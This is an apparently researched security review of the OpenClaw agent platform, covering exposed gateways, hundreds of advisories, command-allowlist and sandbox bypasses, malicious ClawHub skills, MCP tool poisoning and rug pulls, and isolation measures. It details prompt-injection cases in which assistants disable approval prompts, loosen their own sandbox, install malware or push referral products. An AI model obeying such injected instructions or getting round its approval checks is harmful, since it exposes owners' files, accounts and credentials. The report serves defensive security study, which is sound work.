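Some of the difference between the counts is real growth. Jeremy Turner of SecurityScorecard says in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* that exposure to a flaw usually shrinks after the first scan as people install the patch, but OpenClaw's grew because new users kept arriving. The rest of the difference comes from how the counts were made. A total collected over thirteen days includes servers that were gone by the end, and a search by page title misses anyone who has changed the title or uses another name. One address can also host several instances.

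If the figures in the last two rows are both correct counts of the same thing, seven in eight exposed gateways disappeared within a week. It is much more likely that Maor's search was broader and matched things that were not working gateways. For February and March, the safer estimate is tens of thousands of exposed gateways at a time.

"Exploitable" also needs care, because an old version is a good reason to worry about a server but does not mean that a stranger can take it over just by connecting. SecurityScorecard relied on version evidence, such as the 78 per cent of control panels that still showed one of the older names. It lists three published flaws: the one-click takeover, which needs the owner to click a link; a flaw in the macOS app, which needs a crafted project path; and the Docker flaw. Censys found that most of the gateways it could see still required a token.

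SecurityScorecard's totals are also hard to reconcile. Its first edition called 63 per cent of deployments exploitable, but the 12,812 vulnerable instances it reported are 45 per cent of its 28,663 addresses. The later edition links 53,300 exposed instances to earlier breaches, more than the number of addresses it found.

Censys placed at least 30 per cent of these machines with one hosting company, Alibaba Cloud, and Cruz found that rented servers were the most common arrangement, so most of the machines were probably not laptops. A rented server may hold no personal files, but it has the same API keys and OAuth grants as a laptop if the owner has connected the same accounts.

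### What thieves have taken

The clearest case of theft with an assistant's help predates OpenClaw. In August 2025, attackers published malicious releases of Nx, a tool that developers use to build JavaScript projects. The code ran on installation and looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it ran it with permission prompts switched off and instructions to search the disk for files likely to hold secrets. It then uploaded the results to public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts, where others could copy them too.

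The malware was already running as the user and could have searched the disk without the assistant. But the assistant could recognise likely secrets from a description, so the attackers did not have to list every file name in advance.

Information stealers are programs that copy passwords, cookies and wallets in bulk and send them to the attacker. In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that tracks these programs, reported that one had taken a victim's OpenClaw files, including the gateway token and the keys that identify the device. It had no component written for OpenClaw and had collected the files in a general sweep. This is only one confirmed victim, but OpenClaw's files are plain text in a predictable folder, and such sweeps are designed to find files like that.

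Attackers have also used OpenClaw's popularity to spread data-stealing malware. Li and colleagues describe skills that tricked users into installing Atomic Stealer, which takes browser credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Their figure counts the malicious skills investigators found, not the victims.

On 22 February, someone on the criminal marketplace BreachForums offered access to a British chief executive's computer for 25,000 dollars in cryptocurrency. According to VentureBeat, the main attraction was the executive's OpenClaw assistant. The seller promised every conversation with it, the company's production database, Telegram bot tokens and API keys for a share-dealing account. Researchers at Cato Networks documented the listing three days later. VentureBeat treats it as proof of what can happen, but the description of the goods comes from the seller, and VentureBeat's account does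 not show that the intruder got in through OpenClaw. The listing does suggest that criminals now think an assistant's memory is worth advertising.

Attempted thefts are much easier to document than successful ones, because researchers can record them with a decoy server. Cruz quotes the operators of a decoy on OpenClaw's default port, who saw the first probes within minutes. The more capable visitors ignored the model and targeted the gateway directly, using method names from OpenClaw's source code. On another decoy, the SANS Internet Storm Center recorded 52 requests between 10 March and 13 April from someone looking for files connected with OpenClaw, Claude and similar tools.

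## Failures in the program around the model

The decoy's visitors who ignored the model and targeted the gateway were looking for mistakes in ordinary code, and OpenClaw had many. Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University sorted 470 OpenClaw security advisories and found that only 11 concern the text the model reads. Many of the others describe bugs that could occur in any program, such as a check that compares the wrong field or a setting that nobody validated.

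### 470 advisories in eleven weeks

The advisories date from 31 January to 15 April 2026 and came in three waves. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by 16 February, at about 4 a day. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, at more than 12 a day, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first batch. Another 247 arrived by mid-April, at about 5 a day.

Suwansathit and colleagues classify the flaws by attack surface, the part of the program where an attacker encounters them, and by the stage of an attack at which they help. The paper counts flaws only by surface, and marks which stages each surface can serve. It doesn't explain how its authors collected the advisories or handled duplicates, or who did the classifying, so small differences between the rows below mean little.

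| Attack surface | February set | Full set, April | Share of full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel input (messages from chat services) | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy (which commands may run) | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch (command, file and browser tools) | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugin and skill distribution | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
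| Agent context window | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | 0 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Model provider interface | 0 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Messages between agents | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

The paper presents its detailed analysis as covering all 470 advisories, but most of the numbers there come from the February set of 190. For example, it mentions 13 high-severity gateway flaws, while the full set has 47, plus 7 critical ones. Dividing 13 by the full set's 121 gateway flaws would suggest that about a tenth were serious, when the real share is 45 per cent. The February set doesn't match the end of a wave either, since the first two waves add up to 223 advisories. The advisory counts given below for individual types of flaw are from the February set.

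The gateway leads the table partly because every other component depends on its permission checks. *OpenClaw < 2026.3.31* (2026), a record from the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, describes a typical case. A program connecting to the gateway could declare its own permissions. In one login mode, where a proxy authenticates the user, the gateway failed to discard that declaration, so a program with an ordinary login could make itself an administrator.

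The 11 advisories on the context window are a poor guide to how much prompt injection matters, because a successful injection may involve no faulty code, and then there is often no advisory. These advisories concern specific routes by which outside text reached a place where the model would trust it. For instance, OpenClaw put information about Slack channels, which other people can write, into the model's standing instructions.

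Another of these flaws involved the prompts that one OpenClaw agent session can send to another. OpenClaw stored these prompts as if the user had typed them, so an attacker who had influenced one session could use it to give instructions to any session it could contact. The fix records where each prompt came from and keeps these prompts out of the memory that later sessions use. It also puts a short label in front of each prompt when the model reads it, though the model still has to act sensibly on the label.

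In other counts, too, failures of permission and trust far outnumber failures in the model's input. Working from users' reports, Akhond and colleagues assigned 521 weakness labels and put 184 of them (35.3 per cent) under access control. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked* (2026), an openly hostile blog post, sorts 119 OpenClaw flaws by its own scheme. It puts 88 under misplaced trust or faulty permission checks and only three (2.5 per cent) under the model. That share is close to the 2.3 per cent in the table, although the two sets of flaws presumably overlap.

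### Senders identified by a name they can change

OpenClaw's chat adapters can use an allowlist to accept messages only from listed senders. Anyone who gets past this check has the same authority as the assistant.

Nextcloud Talk, a chat service that organisations can run on their own servers, gives each account a fixed ID and a display name that its owner can change. OpenClaw accepted a user if either one matched an entry on the allowlist. If the list contained the ID "alice", anyone who changed their display name to "alice" could give the assistant instructions.

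The fix mainly deleted code. The function that checks senders no longer receives the display name, so it can't match on it by mistake. According to GitHub's *Nextcloud Talk allowlist bypass via actor.name display name spoofing*, the fix was released in version 2026.2.6, and the flaw affected only owners who had separately installed the Nextcloud plugin.

Telegram gives each account a permanent number. Users can also register a username, which someone else can claim if they give it up. OpenClaw accepted usernames on its allowlist, so an owner who had listed a friend's username would admit whoever later claimed it. One of OpenClaw's automated tests checked that a listed username was accepted. Since the fix, the same test checks that it is rejected.

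The new version accepts only numbers, which would have locked out everyone an owner had listed by username. The maintainers therefore added a repair tool that looks up the number behind each listed name on Telegram. The tool presumably records whoever holds the username on the day it runs, so if the name has already changed hands, a stranger's number goes onto the list.

Thirteen of the 35 channel advisories have this cause, including flaws in the adapters for Discord, Google Chat, Matrix and iMessage. Suwansathit and colleagues blame the way OpenClaw grew, with developers writing a separate adapter for each of its 15 messaging platforms and no shared code for deciding who a sender is. They argue that one shared function would have prevented all thirteen. That seems right for this mistake, since each platform documents which identifier is permanent.

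But a permanent number helps only if the message really comes from Telegram. Telegram can deliver messages through a webhook, a web address on the owner's side that receives each new message. If the owner had not set a secret for that address, OpenClaw might accept a forged message with any sender number the attacker chose, according to GitLab's *OpenClaw has a potential access-group authorization bypass if channel type lookup fails* (2026). Ten channel advisories concern webhooks that failed to verify where a message came from. The adapter for the telephone service Twilio had an option to skip this verification, which its documentation called "less secure".

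The confusion of names with identities appeared again after these repairs. In April, the Nextcloud Talk adapter was found to recognise permitted chat rooms by name, though each room has a fixed token and two rooms can share a name. GitLab's *Duplicate Advisory* (2026) is a second notice of that flaw and was later withdrawn. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-w5ww-7chg-mxcq* (2026) reported that some interactive controls in Telegram could mark the user as authorised before OpenClaw checked the list of people allowed to give commands.

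### Commands judged by their text

An owner who wants some control over commands without approving each one can switch on a command allowlist. OpenClaw then works out from a command's text which program it would start and checks whether that program is on the list. If it is, the text usually goes to the shell, which interprets it again by its own rules. When the two interpretations differ, the computer carries out an action that OpenClaw did not approve.

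Developers fixed three such differences between 22 and 24 February.

The shell lets a user split a command across two lines and joins them before running it. OpenClaw's checker handled the line break incorrectly, so it detected only a harmless, permitted program and approved text that contained a second command once the lines were joined. The checker now refuses any command containing such a break. GitLab's *OpenClaw has an exec allowlist bypass via command substitution/backticks inside double quotes* (2026) describes a simpler way of hiding one command inside another, which version 2026.2.2 had already fixed.

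**Programs that start other programs.** When OpenClaw asks for approval to run a program, the owner can choose "allow always", and OpenClaw stores the program's location for next time. Some programs, called wrappers, only start another program, so OpenClaw has to store the inner program's location instead. It recognised several wrappers but not busybox, a single file containing many small tools, including a shell. An owner who permanently approved one harmless command run through busybox's shell had in effect approved every other command run that way.

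**Shortened options.** OpenClaw let owners list certain programs as safe to run without approval, as long as the command didn't use particular options. Owners could list `sort`, for example, which puts lines of text in order but has an option that makes it start another program. Many command-line tools accept a shortened option name if it is unambiguous, but the checker only blocked the full name, so a shortened form of the forbidden option got through. The checker now expands abbreviations first and refuses options it doesn't recognise.

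These flaws apply only under narrow conditions. GitHub's *OpenClaw's system.run allowlist bypass via shell line-continuation command substitution* (2026) limits the first to people who had opted into the allowlist and had not told OpenClaw to ask every time. For the third, GitHub's *OpenClaw's tools.exec.safeBins sort long-option abbreviation bypass can skip exec approval* (2026) lists three required settings, including having sort on the list of safe programs. Owners who let the assistant run anything had no check to bypass, so the flaws affected people who had taken some care over security and probably thought the allowlist was protecting them.

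Busybox remained a problem after the first repair. GitHub's *OpenClaw's exec allow-always can be bypassed via unrecognized multiplexer shell wrappers* (2026) lists 2026.2.23 as the version with the fix. Corgea's *GHSA-2cq5-mf3v-mx44*, a security company's copy of a later advisory, describes another busybox flaw that affected releases from that version until 2026.4.12. Busybox could still hide which of its tools was about to run, so the owner's approval meant less. OpenClaw now treats busybox as a program it can't inspect and refuses to approve unsafe uses of it.

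Two related mistakes came to light between those fixes. GitHub's *OpenClaw has a gateway exec allowlist allow-always bypass via unregistered /usr/bin/script wrapper* (2026) describes another wrapper that OpenClaw did not recognise. GitLab's *GHSA-9q2p-vc84-2rwm* (2026) reports that OpenClaw processed comments in commands, which the shell ignores, so an approval could permanently cover a command that had appeared only in a comment and had never run.

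Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that the checker has to work out how the shell will interpret a command, rather than compare text. They also suggest avoiding the shell for allowlisted commands by giving the operating system the program and its arguments separately. That would fix the problems with broken lines and comments, but it wouldn't help with busybox, which starts other tools without relying on how a shell interprets the text, or with shortened options, which sort itself expands. Those cases still require a checker with some information about each program.

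### Containers that trusted their settings

OpenClaw can run tool calls inside a Docker container, where a program can access only the folders and networks that Docker gives it. Configuration fields determine which folders and networks Docker provides. Until February, OpenClaw copied these fields into its instructions to Docker without checking them.

Some values defeat the purpose of a container. One shares a folder from the host, another connects the container directly to the host's network, and others switch off protections in the operating system. The most dangerous one shares Docker's control socket, which programs use to send Docker commands. A program inside the container could use the socket to start a second container with access to the whole disk, and so take over the machine.

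An attacker first has to get such a value into the configuration. GitHub's *GHSA-w235-x559-36mg* (2026) mentions attackers who can influence the sandbox settings and owners who paste in settings from an untrusted source. Suwansathit and colleagues add malicious plugins and agent sessions that can write to the configuration. In such a session, an injected instruction could lead the assistant to loosen its own sandbox.

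The fix, in version 2026.2.15, added 691 lines and removed six. It includes a new module that refuses to share sensitive folders or any folder that contains them. Suwansathit and colleagues take the size of the change as evidence that OpenClaw had relied on Docker's defaults and never enforced isolation itself. An owner who kept those defaults had a working sandbox, but OpenClaw would not have stopped a later change from weakening it.

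The new check was incomplete. It blocked the host's network but let a sandbox join another container's network and reach any service that container could reach. GitHub's *OpenClaw has a sandbox network isolation bypass via docker.network=container:<id>* (2026) lists 2026.2.24 as the version that fixed this. It recommends allowing only network modes known to be safe, because a list of forbidden modes works only if it includes every unsafe one.

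GitHub rates the network flaw moderate and points out that an attacker must already be able to change trusted settings. VulnCheck scores it 9.3 out of 10, which is critical. An administrator who repairs critical flaws first would fix this one sooner if the scanner used VulnCheck's database rather than GitHub's.

### How moderate flaws combine

A severity score describes one flaw at a time and counts its preconditions in its favour. A second flaw can supply those preconditions.

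Version 2026.2.13 contained both the Telegram username flaw, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames* (2026), and the broken-line flaw, which GitHub rates moderate. Suppose an owner of that version had listed a friend's abandoned username and allowed the assistant to run a few harmless commands. A stranger who claimed the username could message the assistant and ask for a command that looked harmless but hid another. The stranger would need the username flaw to instruct the assistant directly and the broken-line flaw to get the hidden command past the command allowlist. With both, the stranger could run commands as the owner if the model went along with the request.

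Repairing the username check alone wouldn't have been enough, because the broken-line flaw remained until 2026.2.22 and the request for the command could have come from an injected email instead.

The route from a stolen gateway token to running commands had the same property. Suwansathit and colleagues present its three fixes as successive stages, but the first two closed parallel ways of stealing the token, so repairing only one would have left the other open. Without the third fix, an attacker who could reach the gateway could still have used a token found in a log file or public repository to rewrite the list of approved commands.

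There is some doubt about that last stage, because the GitHub advisory the paper cites for it, *OpenClaw Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Node Invoke Approval Bypass* (2026), describes a different mechanism. In the advisory, a client with a valid login bypasses the approval check by adding internal fields to its request. Either mechanism would let an attacker with a stolen token run commands, so the combined attack remains plausible.

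The severity is also disputed. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.14* scores the flaw in the cited advisory 9.4, which is critical rather than moderate or high. If that score is right, the chain shows how an attacker could meet the conditions for exploiting a flaw that was already critical, which makes it a weaker example of small problems adding up to a large one.

Suwansathit and colleagues argue that these combinations will persist as long as each part of OpenClaw makes its own trust decisions. The tool code was written on the assumption that it would receive only safe gateway addresses. In the gateway, permission to run commands was treated as permission to change the approval rules. Neither part had information about the whole path from the model's output to the command on the host. The researchers propose a single checkpoint that tracks whether the owner, the model or another session started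 a request and uses that information to evaluate the command.

The paper doesn't test this proposal. Blocking any step an attack needs also stops that attack, so repairing one component at a time does reduce the number of routes, but nobody has a complete list of them. A single checkpoint would help with that, but it could still accept an injected request as the owner's.

### Similar flaws in commercial coding assistants

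Two of these three types of mistake had appeared in commercial products before OpenClaw existed. In 2025 the code editor Cursor was updated to fix CVE-2025-54131, which let a command hidden inside a permitted one run without approval. The flaw affected only users who had switched from the default setting, which prompts before every command, to an allowlist. Anthropic fixed CVE-2025-54795, an error in Claude Code's command analysis that let an untrusted command bypass the confirmation prompt.

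Claude Code also had a flaw in its file restrictions, CVE-2025-54794. To decide whether a file was inside the permitted folder, it compared the beginning of the file's path with the folder's name as text, so a file in a different folder whose name began the same way could pass. As with OpenClaw's allowlist, the check matched the text without confirming what it referred to.

GitHub Copilot had a flaw similar to the container problem. Copilot could edit a project's settings file without asking, and one setting turned off approval requests. An injected instruction could lead it to change that setting and then run commands without approval. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, in August 2025.

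These products have no close equivalent to OpenClaw's sender checks, because coding assistants mostly take instructions from the person at the keyboard. Channel input accounts for a quarter of OpenClaw's advisories, so part of its large total comes from a feature the others largely lack. The handful of commercial cases shows that experienced companies make similar mistakes, but not how often.

### Why the counts are a poor measure of safety

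The number of advisories depends heavily on how many people are looking for flaws. OpenClaw was famous and its code was public, so anyone could search it. Advisories fell from more than 12 a day in late February to about 5 a day afterwards, but that drop is not a reliable measure of how much the code's security changed.

Automated tools can raise the total even faster. flyingpenguin counted 39 OpenClaw advisories that GitHub published on 17 April, two days after the period studied by Suwansathit and colleagues ended. flyingpenguin attributes the batch to one person running one tool, mainly because the same names recur in the credits, but has not confirmed this. If the study had continued for those two days, it might have included 8 per cent more advisories.

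Some flaws also appear in more than one advisory. GitHub's *OpenClaw is vulnerable to validation bypass through GNU long-option abbreviations* (2026) describes the shortened-option flaw in sort under a second identifier and scores it 9.9, while the other advisory scores it 8.8. Two more notices about sort, GitLab's *In OpenClaw, manually adding sort to tools.exec.safeBins could bypass allowlist approval* (2026) and GitLab's *OpenClaw's non-default safeBins sort configuration can bypass intended allowlist approval constraints* (2026), point to the same code change. Depending on how the paper treated such cases, its 470 advisories may describe noticeably fewer than 470 separate flaws.

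The number of advisories also depends on a project's willingness to publish them. OpenClaw's maintainers issued advisories for flaws that affect only an optional plugin or an unusual combination of settings. Another developer might fix the same flaws in a routine update without mentioning them. A company that can fix a flaw on its own servers has less reason to announce it. A short list of advisories may result from careful programming, a failure to disclose flaws, or a lack of outside interest.

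Repeated flaws are more informative than the total number of flaws. flyingpenguin argues that the bugs reported in February mostly stayed fixed, while missing permission checks kept returning because developers write the checks afresh for every new chat service. Suwansathit and colleagues' findings on the adapters agree with the claim about permission checks. The claim about the February bugs is too generous, since busybox needed another repair within two months and the new container check needed one within days.

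## Malicious add-ons, tool servers and project files

An attacker doesn't need a flaw in OpenClaw's code if the owner installs something the attacker wrote. Skills, MCP servers and the settings files inside a software project can give an assistant new instructions or start new programs, and they often come from strangers.

### How a skill reaches the model

A skill's name, description and instructions are in a file named SKILL.md. When an owner installs a skill from ClawHub, OpenClaw downloads the skill's folder to the assistant's workspace. The runtime later reads SKILL.md from disk and puts its text in the model's context.

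Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw did not verify a skill's signature or compare its files with a list of expected hashes (short fingerprints that change when a file changes), and that nothing filtered its text before the model received it. The runtime also gave that text the same standing as instructions from the operator, the person who runs the assistant, whereas OpenClaw labels an email as a tool result.

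A signature would have fixed only part of this. It shows who published the files and that nobody has changed them since, which helps if someone tampers with a legitimate skill. But a criminal can sign a malicious skill too. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026), a study by staff of the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA using data from 31 May 2026, describes signing as a proposal that ClawHub had not yet implemented.

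### A finance skill with a false prerequisite

One skill on ClawHub, named yahoofinance, was supposed to fetch share prices but contained nothing that could do so. Suwansathit and colleagues describe how the attack worked:

1. The publisher wrote in SKILL.md that the skill needed a helper program, whose name resembled OpenClaw's own, and gave separate installation instructions for Windows and macOS.
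2. The owner asks for a share price. The model has the false prerequisite in its context as a trusted instruction, so it tells the owner to install the helper first.
3. On Windows, the owner downloads an archive and runs the program inside. On macOS, the owner copies a command from a public text-sharing page into the Terminal.
4. The macOS command fetches a script from the attacker's server and executes it with the user's authority.

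OpenClaw's command allowlist and approval prompts apply only to commands the assistant runs, so they did not check this one, which the owner ran. The trick is the same as in a phishing email, except that the advice comes from a program the owner relies on.

Sometimes the assistant does the installation itself. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill posing as a Google Workspace tool, whose instructions led the assistant to download and run a fake helper. An approval prompt could have stopped this, but OpenClaw's default settings for a single trusted user don't include one.

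Skills like these may never have CVE IDs, because the CVE rules treat deliberately malicious code separately from mistakes in honest software.

### Why scanning the files found little

A virus scanner checks files for known malware and suspicious code, and the finance skill's folder contained neither. The registry could scan only a short text with instructions to install something. The attackers had encrypted the Windows program and kept it on another site. Reaching the macOS script took two steps, first through the text-sharing page and then through the attackers' server.

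Legitimate skills may also require users to install software. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced 9 per cent of scanners' false alarms to ordinary software installation. One scanner flagged the official installation command for SDKMAN, a legitimate developer tool, because someone might one day compromise its download site.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that the attackers could also replace the malware by editing the text-sharing page, without publishing a new version of the skill. A clean scan of the skill could therefore be out of date within minutes.

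Attackers can also split an attack between text and code. Guo and colleagues describe skills whose instructions lead the assistant to prepare a file, which a bundled script then uses to complete the attack. Neither half has to look malicious on its own. Scanners made for software packages examine the script, and filters for prompt injection examine the text. The researchers tested 12 detection tools and found that combining the two kinds did not reveal the connection between the halves.

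### How many skills are malicious

Unit 42 cites an estimate by the security company Bitdefender that about 17 per cent of the skills it analysed in the first weeks carried malicious payloads. Larger studies later found well under 1 per cent.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills in January from two registries other than ClawHub. They searched for suspicious patterns with the help of a language model, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials and checked whether it sent those credentials out or made connections that its documentation did not mention. Two researchers reviewed the remaining 762 skills by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious. Of the harmful features they labelled in those 157, 84.2 per cent were in SKILL.md and 8.5 per cent in executable code.

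The labels are less certain than this procedure makes them seem. Yang and colleagues reviewed the same 157 skills but required evidence that the author meant to harm the user. They judged 95 malicious, 34 benign and the rest risky or unclear. Liu and colleagues treat the registries' removal of all 157 as confirmation, but a registry may remove a doubtful skill without deciding that its author meant harm.

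Liu and colleagues also missed some attacks. They rechecked a tenth of the candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9 per cent were real attacks that needed several sessions to begin. That implies about 80 more attacks among the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. The two errors are of similar size, so the total may be roughly right even though many individual labels are wrong. Skills that matched no suspicious pattern never reached the sandbox.

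*MalSkills* (2026) reports a scan of Wild-Skills-150K, a collection of skills from seven registries. The scanner flagged 620 skills, and two researchers confirmed 400 as malicious, so more than a third of the warnings were false. All seven registries had malicious skills. *ClawdPwned* reports a smaller audit of ClawHub against a standard list of language-model risks.

| Source | Skills examined | How researchers identified malicious ones | Malicious | Share |
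|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Research, cited by Koc and colleagues | 2,857 on ClawHub | Company audit | 341 | 11.9% |
| Snyk, cited by Guo and colleagues | 3,984 on ClawHub | Confirmed payloads | 76 | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 on ClawHub | Audit against a risk list | 49 "likely" | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on two other registries | Patterns, sandbox, manual review | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 on seven registries | Scanner, then manual review | 400 | about 0.3% |
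| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub | ClawHub's automated verdict | 206 | 0.3% |

Registries had grown enormously and removed many of the early malicious skills, so the lower shares don't show that attackers lost interest. Koi Research's count later rose from 341 to 824 as ClawHub grew.

The counts also measure uploads rather than victims, and one person with a script can upload hundreds of skills. Guo and colleagues gathered 703 malicious skills from public sources and found that 81 per cent came from two accounts. A false dependency, like the finance skill's helper program, appeared in 86.3 per cent of the skills. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from that collection, 193 skills remained, and they judged 148 of them malicious.

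### What ClawHub has changed

ClawHub first responded in February 2026 by sending every skill to VirusTotal, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). VirusTotal checks files with about seventy antivirus engines and also has a language model describe what the code does. ClawHub approved skills rated benign, put a warning on suspicious ones, blocked downloads of malicious ones, and repeated the scan daily. OpenClaw warned in its announcement that a harmful instruction in natural language "won't trigger a virus signature".

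Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two of them, published on 17 May, offered help with the charting service TradingView and used the same method as the finance skill, including the text-sharing page. ClawHub's audit had passed one of the two. Another skill carried its malicious command in a README file padded with 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. Researchers at the software company JFrog had disclosed that skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

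The remaining two skills made money without installing malware. One, money-radar, posed as a financial adviser. Its instructions led the assistant to download a list of about 60 products from a website before answering any question, and to recommend those products through the publisher's referral links. The publisher could change the list after installation. The other skill had many people's assistants pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to push up the price of a new token. After Unit 42 reported all five skills, ClawHub deleted them and banned the accounts.

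On 1 June, ClawHub announced that it would also use NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which checks for hidden instructions and mismatches between a skill's stated purpose and its contents. ClawScan, a language-model reviewer, uses the scanners' results and the publisher's history to reach a verdict on each skill before it appears in the catalogue. According to OpenClaw, each skill now comes with a card that lists its publisher, origin, abilities and scan results, which ClawHub verifies itself.

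According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawHub had added A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, by late November. An earlier edition of the document listed VirusTotal as an input, but VirusTotal no longer appears among the audit's components. A.I.G cannot inspect compiled Python files, and ClawHub will reject any skill that contains them until Tencent releases its fix for CVE-2026-84809.

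Using several scanners makes sense because they detect different things. In Koc and colleagues' data, SkillSpector flagged 48.7 per cent of all skills and VirusTotal 7.7 per cent, but SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawHub's own static rules all flagged the same skill in only 468 cases. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan classified as malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. Fifty of the 206 had not been flagged by any scanner, so ClawScan must have relied on other information, such as the publisher's record. Its verdicts are automated, and the published data include no human labels to check them against.

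Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. ClawHub's static rules found only 7.4 per cent of the malicious skills and blocked none of the benign ones. SkillSpector, running with GPT-5.4, found 94.2 per cent of the malicious skills but also blocked 22.2 per cent of the benign ones. Skill-vetter, a community tool that no registry in the study used, had the best balance. With the open model Qwen3.6, it found 93.0 per cent of the malicious skills and blocked 6.3 per cent of the benign ones.

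More than a third of the false findings concerned access to credentials or local data. One detector blocked a telephone skill for sending its API key to the service that had issued it. Many of the misses were attacks that a detector had found and then dismissed, including 324 of the 412 misses by A.I.G across three models.

A false-alarm rate of 6.3 per cent is high when malicious skills are rare. If 300 skills in a registry of 100,000 are malicious, a detector as accurate as skill-vetter would find 279 of them but also block about 6,300 harmless ones, so only one in 24 blocked skills would be malicious. ClawHub warns users about suspicious skills instead of removing them. This keeps thousands of useful skills available but leaves the decision to the user, and 37.8 per cent of the catalogue was marked suspicious in May.

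### MCP servers and the descriptions they send

An MCP server might let an assistant search a company's documents or add an event to a calendar. Many MCP servers are programs that run on the user's own computer. A command in the assistant's settings starts the program, which then runs under the user's account. Others run elsewhere, and the assistant connects to them over the internet.

When the assistant connects to a tool server, the server sends a list of its tools, with each tool's name, input format and a description in ordinary language. The runtime puts the list in the model's context so that the model can choose among the tools.

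Koc and colleagues point out that a model may treat a tool's description as an instruction. The developer of a weather tool could use its description to tell the model to read a private file first and include the contents in the request. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. The attack can work even if the model never calls the weather tool, because the description is still in the model's context and can affect how it uses other tools.

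A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved it, which researchers call a rug pull. The assistant requests the list of tools again when it reconnects, and if it has recorded only that the user approved the server, the new description enters the context without another approval. An assistant can guard against this by storing a fingerprint of each description and asking the user again when one changes. But the operator of a remote server can still change what a tool does without changing its description, just as money-radar's publisher could change the product list without changing the skill.

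It is unclear how common tool poisoning is. Liu and colleagues left MCP servers out of their study. SkillSpector reported possible tool poisoning in 5,084 ClawHub skills, but ClawScan rated 1,621 of those clean, so the reports justify little more than a closer look.

A server that isn't malicious can still endanger the computer if its code contains a mistake. CVE-2025-53110 affected the Filesystem server, one of the example servers that the MCP project publishes. The owner lists the folders the server may open, but the server compared only the beginning of a requested path with that list. Claude Code's file restrictions had the same flaw. An injected instruction could therefore get the assistant to open files outside the listed folders. Version 2025.7.1 fixed the check.

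A malicious server can also attack the program that connects to it. CVE-2025-6514 is a flaw in mcp-remote, which lets assistants designed for local MCP servers use remote ones. During login, the remote server supplies the web address of its authorisation page. mcp-remote passed this address to the operating system without adequate checks, so a crafted address could run a command on the user's computer. The flaw has a severity score of 9.6 and affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15; version 0.1.16 fixes it. The attack happens before the model receives any tool descriptions, so neither a more resistant model nor a gate on tool calls would have stopped it.

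### Project files that run commands

Coding assistants also read settings from the project they are working on. A team can use these settings to share an MCP server or a hook, which is a command that the assistant's program runs automatically at a set point, such as after each edit. The settings are ordinary files in the repository, so a developer who downloads a stranger's code also gets the stranger's settings. The assistant's program starts the commands itself, so an attacker doesn't need to manipulate the model.

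Claude Code therefore asks whether the user trusts a folder before it runs anything from it. Because of a flaw in that step, CVE-2025-59536, versions before 1.0.111 could execute a project's code before the user had answered. An attacker only had to persuade a developer to start Claude Code in a folder the attacker had prepared. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.111, and installations with automatic updates received the fix.

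Cursor had a flaw, CVE-2025-54136, that resembles a rug pull. Cursor did not tie a user's approval of an MCP server in a project's settings to the command that started the server. Someone with write access to a shared repository could wait until a colleague had approved a harmless entry and then replace its command, which Cursor would run without asking. Since version 1.3, Cursor has asked for approval again whenever the entry changes.

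Liu and colleagues cite 24 CVEs in AI-powered code editors, as well as backdoors that attackers placed in configuration files. The fixes in Claude Code and Cursor still depend on how the user answers a prompt, and a developer who has just downloaded a project to run it is likely to say yes.

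## Limiting the damage a hijacked assistant can do

Once a developer has trusted a stranger's project, or a model has followed an instruction hidden in an email, the attacker can use whatever authority the owner gave the assistant. The owner can reduce that authority beforehand. Suppose an assistant on a laptop can use its owner's mail, calendar and shell, and it follows the instructions in the fake accountant's email. The harm then depends mostly on limits outside the model.

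### A separate account or machine

The simplest limit is to run the assistant under its own user account. The operating system then blocks its commands from opening the owner's SSH keys or browser profile, even if an attacker controls what the model requests. A virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) or a second physical computer separates the assistant from the owner's files more strongly.

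Akhond and colleagues collected 543 security suggestions from Reddit comments about OpenClaw, and 17 per cent of them were to use isolation, including virtual machines and containers. These are opinions from people who run the program, and the researchers didn't test whether the advice works.

Running the assistant on a second machine protects the owner's laptop but does little for their online accounts. If the owner connects the same mailbox, a hijacked assistant can still forward their mail. The separation also interferes with ordinary requests. The assistant can't find last month's electricity bill in a folder it can't open, and an attacker who hijacks the assistant can reach every folder the owner shares with it.

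### A sandbox around commands

A sandbox applies a similar limit to individual commands. It needs to restrict access to both files and network addresses. If it restricts only files, a hostile command can send out everything in the folders it is allowed to open. Network limits alone don't stop a command from deleting the owner's files, and it may still leak data through an address the owner allowed. For example, if the assistant is allowed to contact GitHub to fetch code, a command can probably also upload data to an attacker's repository there.

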